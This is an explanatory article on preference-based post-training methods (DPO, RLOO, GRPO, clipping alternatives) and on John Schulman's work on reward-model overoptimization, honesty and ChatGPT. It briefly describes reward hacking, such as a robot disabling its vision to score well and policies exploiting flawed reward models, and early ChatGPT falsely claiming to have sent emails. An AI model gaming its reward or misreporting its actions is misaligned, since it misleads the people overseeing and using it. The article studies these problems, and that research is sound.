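In 2023 a Stanford group found a way to use human comparisons without PPO. As the previous section explained, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read that equation backwards. If a policy is the best one for some reward, its probabilities reveal what the reward is, up to a constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula only uses the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels, leaving

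P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log[π(y₁|x)/ρ(y₁|x)] − β · log[π(y₂|x)/ρ(y₂|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy until this formula gives the labellers' actual choices the highest possible probability. At the start π equals ρ and every prediction is 50 per cent. If training makes the preferred answer e⁵ times as likely as before and the rejected one e⁵ times less likely, then at β = 0.1 the prediction rises to σ(1), or 73 per cent. The method needs no reward model or critic, and the policy doesn't have to write anything during training.

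That last saving may also be a weakness, because the policy learns only from existing answers. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most careful later comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall.

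The breakdown by skill is more informative than the average. PPO's lead in coding (2.9 points) appeared on every dataset. Its lead in safety (2.3 points) came almost entirely from one dataset, a collection of votes by chatbot users, on which DPO's safety score fell to 67 and PPO's only to 79. DPO led in truthfulness by 2.5 points. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between PPO and DPO. With DPO alone, the average score was 6.3 points higher on the best of the five datasets than on the worst. DPO was a reasonable choice for a developer short of computing power.

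### REINFORCE and RLOO: no critic and no clipping

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, kept reinforcement learning but argued that most of PPO's components solve a problem that language models don't have. A robot's policy starts out random, so its gradient estimates are very noisy and one bad update can ruin it. A language model is already competent when this training starts, and it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, which reduces the noise. If this is right, there is no reason to accept the bias from GAE's critic in exchange for less noise, and clipping is rarely needed to prevent dangerous updates.

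They tested both claims on a 7-billion-parameter model. Reward fell steadily as they lowered GAE's λ from 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, to 0. Clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and removing it either made no difference or helped slightly.

They also treated the whole answer as a single action, rather than each token, because the reward model scores only the finished answer and nothing unpredictable happens between tokens. This allows the use of REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient method from 1992, with a running average of past rewards as the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) improves the baseline by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the average of the others. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the baseline is 1/3 for the first answer and 2/3 for the second, so their advantages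 are +2/3 and −2/3.

GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers beat the reference answers in the dataset:

| Win rate (%) | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The PPO results in the last column look wrong. PPO's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, and it lost to DPO by 30 points. Ivison and colleagues trained on the same collection of dialogues and found that PPO and DPO performed about equally well. The models and tests differed, but a gap that large suggests that PPO was badly tuned here. One complaint about PPO was that it is hard to tune, so bad tuning would also count against it, but it makes the table weak evidence that a well-tuned PPO would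 lose. The tests of λ and clipping are more convincing because they change one part at a time.

### GRPO: no critic, but PPO's clip

The method that spread furthest keeps one of the parts that Ahmadian and colleagues discarded. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question, as RLOO does, but updates the policy with PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The advantage of answer i is

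Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same four answers to a mathematics problem might earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. These rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so useless steps in a correct solution also get credit, which a good critic could prevent.

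GRPO raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on easier word problems. DeepSeek then used GRPO for its reasoning model R1 in 2025, and R1's success made the method popular.

GRPO's KL penalty also uses an estimator that Schulman proposed. Computing the KL divergence exactly means summing over every possible answer, so in practice researchers estimate it from samples. The usual estimate for a token is −log r, where r is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. This is right on average, but it is noisy and often negative, while the true KL divergence is never negative. If the policy gives a token 50 per cent and the reference model 60, then r = 1.2 and the estimate is −0.18. In the blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) proposed adding r − 1,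 which averages to zero. The new estimate, (r − 1) − log r, is 0.018 in the example and can never be negative. In a test where the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for the usual estimate and 1.4 times for the new one. According to the blog post *Three ways to estimate the KL penalty* (2026), DeepSeek's models use this estimator by default.

Schulman's post is about measuring the divergence, but GRPO puts the estimate into the objective and differentiates it. On average, this gives the gradient of the divergence from the reference model to the policy, rather than from the policy to the reference model. The two gradients are nearly equal while the models are close, but differ more as the policy moves away from the reference model.

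### Changes to GRPO and to the clip

Most work in 2025 and 2026 has tried to fix GRPO's instability over long training runs. DAPO, from ByteDance, is the best-known set of repairs, and *APPO* (2026) lists four. Three follow directly from the formulas:

- If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. DAPO discards such groups and samples others. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that this improves accuracy but makes training less efficient.
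- GRPO averages the objective over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group at once.
- PPO's clip leaves rare tokens very little room to grow. DAPO sets a separate, higher upper limit, so that the policy doesn't lose its variety too soon.

The fourth repair adjusts the reward of answers that run too long.

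*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO, 2025) computes one probability ratio for the whole answer, because the ratios of single tokens are noisy. GPPO keeps the clip but lets clipped tokens still contribute to the gradient. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, is also designed to let these tokens contribute.

Others have replaced the clip altogether. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, use a quadratic penalty:

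L = ratio · Â − |Â|/(2ε) · (ratio − 1)²

For Â = 1 and ε = 0.2, this objective peaks at a ratio of 1.2, where PPO's objective goes flat. At a ratio of 1.5, PPO's gradient is zero, while the new objective has a slope of −1.5, which pulls the policy back. On mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GRPO became unstable when it reused each batch about eight times and had collapsed in most set-ups by 16. The new method stayed stable for longer and reached about the same accuracy. In a test with a learned reward model, it scored 11.3 on a chatbot benchmark that corrects for length, compared with 7.3 for RLOO. Its scores on general benchmarks fell by 4 to 5 per cent, compared with 12 to 16 per cent for RLOO.

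These results fit with the finding that clipping hardly mattered in RLHF. If the optimizer takes only one step per batch, GRPO and the alternative without clipping are the same algorithm. The more often the optimizer reuses a batch, the further the policy moves from the one that generated the answers, and the more it matters how the algorithm limits that movement.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) returns to TRPO's original idea of limiting the KL divergence itself. After each update, the method checks the new probabilities at each token position. If they are too far from the old ones, it replaces them in the objective with the closest distribution inside the limit, and trains the model towards that. TRPO's theorem concerned the divergence at the worst state, but TRPO limited only the average over states, so a limit at each position is closer to the theorem. The calculation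 would take too much computation over a vocabulary of some 150,000 tokens, but 5 to 10 tokens usually hold more than 99.99 per cent of the probability, and the method ignores nearly all the rest. Replacing clipping with this method raised success rates by about 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in writing code. It helped with PPO, GRPO and GSPO, and some models that failed entirely with clipping learned with it. This is the best evidence so far that clipping, which PPO adopted for simplicity, makes the training of language models less effective.

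A smaller line of work keeps the critic. GAE gives less weight to more distant rewards. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6 per cent of its value, and reasoning models write thousands of tokens. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions for the tokens in between. VAPO (2025), which *CATPO* (2026) cites as the case for learned values, adapts λ to the length of the answer. If critics can be made reliable at that length, they would restore the separate judgment of each step that GRPO gave up.

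### Current practice

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval* (2026) calls GRPO and its variants "a new mainstream paradigm". That is true of published research, and several of the variants come from companies that train large models, but it may not be true of the strongest models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said it had used PPO, but the leading American laboratories have since said little about which algorithm they use.

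The reward has also changed. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run the tests, which provides the source of truth that ChatGPT's training lacked. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It removes the reward model, and often the reference model too. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, trains with DAPO's objective, rewards only correctness in its mathematics stage and omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many projects of this kind now turn the penalty off. One of the penalty's main purposes was to keep the policy producing text on which the reward model's scores were reliable, but a program that compares a number with the right answer works equally well on any text. Training with verifiable rewards, GRPO and no KL penalty keeps only the policy in memory, whereas InstructGPT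 needed four networks.

Rewards based on automatic checks cover only part of what people ask for. About 57 per cent of the customer prompts used for InstructGPT asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 per cent were classification or question answering. No program can check whether a story is good, so training on open-ended requests still needs people, or a model used in their place, to judge quality.

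## John Schulman's work on alignment and post-training

In June 2016, before PPO existed, Schulman and five co-authors, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper tried to turn general worries about accidents into problems that machine-learning researchers could study experimentally. Its running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends only on the mess it can see, it can earn a full score by disabling its vision, which is called reward hacking. If its owner has time to check only a little of its work, the robot has to learn from very sparse feedback, a problem called scalable oversight. The paper also covers harmful side effects, dangerous exploration and situations unlike the training data, but Schulman's later work on language models is mostly about reward hacking and oversight.

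### From games to language models

Schulman kept working on reinforcement learning algorithms and video games for several years. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that even after GPT-2 he wasn't fully convinced that language models would change everything. He became convinced after GPT-3 in 2020, and then redirected his own work and his team's.

He gave his reasons in a 2022 interview with TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. Outside a simulator, nobody can simply program the reward, so defining it is a hard problem, and it gets harder as tasks become more difficult to judge. He also thought language models had a lot of unused ability. They knew a great deal, but their training had only taught them to imitate text, so a better objective could improve them a lot.

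Schulman also said that the quality of the preference data often matters more than the details of the algorithm. Random disagreement among labellers worried him less than consistent bias, since a large noisy dataset can be as good as a small clean one. His example of bias was that people often prefer longer answers, so the model learns to be verbose. Mistakes in the reward model are worse than ordinary prediction errors, because training pushes the policy towards the answers that the reward model overrates.

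### How far a reward model can be trusted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022). They studied how the true quality of a model's answers changes as training raises the reward model's score. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model, which it never trained on.

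The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For PPO, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), with d = √KL

where KL is the divergence of the policy from the model it started as, and R is the gain over that model. The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends down. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain is 1.4 at 4 nats, peaks at 1.8 at 20 nats, drops to 0.8 at 100 nats and is gone at about 148. Whatever the coefficients, this formula puts the point where all the gain has vanished at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. (It can't be right very close to zero, where it has an infinite slope, as the paper acknowledges.)

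Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell, while α was nearly the same for every size. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped a lot, but four passes over the same data gave no improvement. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

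Gao and his co-authors explain the curve with two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In the first, the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point above average on the gold score. This kind of noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. In the second version, the gold score can fall because the proxy becomes inaccurate on answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and his colleagues attribute most of β to this second effect.

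#### Best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty

The simplest alternative to reinforcement learning is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. With this method, the gold score followed d · (α − β · d). The group settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, where the formula still held, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data.

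PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its score also began to fall at a higher KL divergence. Part of a policy's drift during PPO is unrelated to the reward, so 10 nats of KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in the two methods. A developer therefore can't infer much about a safe limit for one method from a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

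Although a KL penalty was standard practice, adding one raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence without improving its gold score. The penalty affected true quality only by stopping the policy from drifting further, which ending the training earlier would also have done. If this holds generally, Ziegler and colleagues might have avoided the gibberish they got without a penalty by stopping training sooner. Gao and his co-authors warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to their settings. They also noticed that PPO's own limit on each update, which slows the drift indirectly, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

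The formula also gives a reason to collect fresh comparisons during training. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by β · d · log k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same across stages and that the distances add up, which the paper did not test.

The experiment has a large gap, because a gold model can measure how far a proxy departs from the labels but not how well the labels reflect what people actually want. OpenAI's copied summaries of 2019 came from a mismatch between labels and wants, which this experiment could not have detected. Gao and his co-authors also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

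#### What later work changed

DPO suffers from overoptimization too, even though it trains no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO curve also fits DPO and its relatives, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

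Gao's group had found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min( log M, K )

The problem is like picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where the expected maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. A policy can't reliably pick out better answers than the comparisons have identified, however far it moves, so the budget should grow with log M. Under their theorem, their largest dataset of 300,000 comparisons could support a budget of at most about 13 nats, even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would double log M but raise the achievable gain by only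 about 40 per cent.

They checked the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. But the formula levels off where Gao's curve falls, so it gives an upper limit on what a developer could achieve and doesn't predict the damage from optimizing too far. The experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy's answers, not PPO. Like the 2024 work, they used a model as the gold standard, so the shape of the curve for human judges is less certain than these fits suggest.

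### Teaching a model what it doesn't know

GPT-3 often produced fluent but false statements. WebGPT, which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2021, was partly an attempt to fix that. The model could search the web, click on links, scroll and quote passages before writing an answer with citations. OpenAI had tried to train agents to use a browser years earlier in its World of Bits project, but that worked from screen pixels and came much too early. WebGPT worked from text, and its training began with human demonstrations and comparisons, as InstructGPT's later did.

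The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the labellers often knew nothing about the subject. The citations were a practical form of scalable oversight because they let a labeller check whether a source supported a claim. Schulman told TalkRL that judging the answers would have been really hard without them. The best version, which picked the best of 64 answers, beat the human demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time and the most popular Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. Schulman was frustrated that a labeller might spend half an hour on a comparison and also rate the answers for accuracy and coherence, but only the final preference turned out to be much use for training.

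In a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, Schulman discussed why language models make so many false statements. When a labeller writes down the answer to an obscure question, the model learns to imitate it. If the model already had the fact from its earlier training, it learns to state facts it has. If it didn't, it learns to answer that kind of question confidently whether or not it has the information. Asking labellers to write "I don't know" more often doesn't solve this, because the model may well have information that they lack, and then it learns to hold back answers it could give. The right answer to imitate depends on what information the model has, which the labeller can't see.

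Reinforcement learning can get around this because it trains the model on scores for its own answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 4. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is more than 0 only if p is above 80 per cent. If wrong answers lost no points, a guess with any chance of being right would score better on average than "I don't know".

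For this to work, the model needs some internal measure of its own confidence. Schulman argued that it has one because training on text rewards accurate probabilities, so a next token that the model gives an 80 per cent chance comes up about 80 per cent of the time. He thought it should therefore be possible to get a model to express uncertainty about whole statements roughly as well as a person does, though this extrapolates from single tokens. The scoring is weaker, because labellers can prefer a wrong answer, and even a correct preference doesn't show whether the worse answer deserved to lose 1 point or 4.

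Imitation can still teach a model about its limits when the labeller knows them. Early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails or called taxis. Schulman said that about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things were enough to fix this, and that the fix generalized to other abilities the model lacked.

### ChatGPT, the Model Spec and two moves

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT. People who ask questions want to ask follow-up questions, so Schulman's team made the next version conversational. They built it on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022, and later played down the browsing because the model knew so much without it. Schulman had only a supporting role in InstructGPT, helping with the reinforcement learning infrastructure, but he led the work on ChatGPT. He told Patel that conversation was a better-defined task than completing text helpfully, because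 labellers already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave.

By the time of that interview, in May 2024, Schulman led post-training at OpenAI. He credited post-training with most of GPT-4's gain of about 100 points in chatbot ratings since its release. He had also worked on the Model Spec, the document OpenAI published that month on how its models should behave. Its rules balance the interests of users, developers who build on the models, OpenAI and everyone else. Schulman wanted models to be mostly "an extension of people's will", without imposing OpenAI's opinions, but he accepted that OpenAI had to block some uses that harm others.

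In the same interview, Schulman said that if human-level AI arrived much sooner than expected, OpenAI might want to slow down training and deployment, and the leading developers would probably have to coordinate so that none of them had to compromise on safety to keep up. When Patel pressed him on what they would wait for, he said he didn't have a good answer. He preferred a steady series of small releases, with tests and monitoring, to a long pause followed by a big jump. He considered RLHF very safe as it was then practised, because the model was trained only to write a message that people would approve of. He expected more trouble from long tasks that involved tools or open-ended goals such as making money.

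Also in May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman AI, resigned, and Schulman took over alignment research. When OpenAI set up a safety and security committee on 28 May, it listed him as Head of Alignment Science. On 5 August he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving because of any lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He left Anthropic in February 2025 and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, the company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

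Schulman returned to written specifications in October 2025, in a study led by Jifan Zhang with four co-authors, mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as business success and fairness, and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' responses diverged sharply on more than 70,000 of the requests. Such disagreement often pointed to places where a specification contradicted itself or left the matter open. The finding is relevant to the Model Spec, which explains its principles through hard cases, because there are far more hard cases than anyone could write out.

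In 2022 Schulman expected AI to do most jobs better than people in about five years, and in 2024 he expected his own job to last about five more. In September 2026, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel asked him to suppose that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036 and to give the most likely technical reason. Schulman answered that each new model impresses people but starts to feel dumb after a month or so, and that this cycle might repeat more times than expected. A model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because its weaker judgment becomes the bottleneck. The question assumed slow progress, so his answer wasn't a prediction of it.

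### Letting people change the models

Schulman's first major publication at Thinking Machines, *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing a model's weights and training a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest correction, of rank 1, has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Schulman and his colleagues found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the moderate amounts of data typical of post-training, as long as it was applied to all the layers, but fell behind on larger datasets. In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 correction matched full fine-tuning. They attributed this to policy gradients learning from the advantage, which provides only about one bit of information per episode. A run with 320,000 answers to mathematics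 problems therefore provides roughly 320,000 bits to store, while a rank-1 correction to an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters.

The lab's first product, Tinker, followed in October 2025. Customers write their own training procedure, and the lab runs it on its computers, using LoRA to adapt models with public weights. Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, has used Tinker since the launch, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic wanted to know whether a model fine-tuned for forecasting would do better than the general-purpose models that the best systems had relied on.

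Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (July 2026) argues more broadly that useful knowledge is scattered among the people who do the work, often in a form they couldn't write down, and that it keeps changing. The statement argues that a few laboratories that train a model and then freeze it can't collect this knowledge, much as central planners couldn't. Chess and mathematics are exceptions because the goal is easy to state and nothing relevant is hidden. The company therefore wants people to be able to train the weights themselves, and it expects alignment to come from many different AIs that disagree and compete. The statement is signed by the company, not by Schulman, but the company's mission of building AI that "extends human will and judgment" is close to what he had told Patel two years earlier.

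The serious objection is misuse, because anyone who can retrain a model can also train away its refusals. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expresses fairly little concern about open models seizing power on their own, because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead, which would leave time to prepare. It presents human misuse as a greater concern because AI can already hack effectively and developers worry that it could help people make biological weapons. Having many different models offers little protection, since a thousand well-behaved ones don't undo the harm from one that helps somebody make a pathogen. In 2024 Schulman had made an exception for uses that hurt other people, but enforcing it requires somebody to still control the model. Thinking Machines can turn away a Tinker customer, but it can't take back weights that are already on someone else's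 computer.

Thinking Machines concedes that people who can shape a model can also shape it for harmful purposes. Its answer is research on making models safer without taking away ownership, and it adds that a single central model that adapts to everyone would be open to repeated attacks. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory essay whose author works on AI safety, gives a more general reply. It argues that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms, as in the McCarthy era, and that in hindsight this was a bad trade. The essay recommends investing in safeguards and relying on evidence about both the risks and the remedies.

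That is a good argument against restricting models based on speculation. It is weaker when the risk is biological weapons, because the first evidence might be an attack. A government can repeal an unnecessary restriction, but nobody can recall published weights. The case for customization is therefore much stronger for models that can't give serious help with such weapons. For the most capable models, it depends on safeguards that survive retraining, which the July statement describes only as a research goal.
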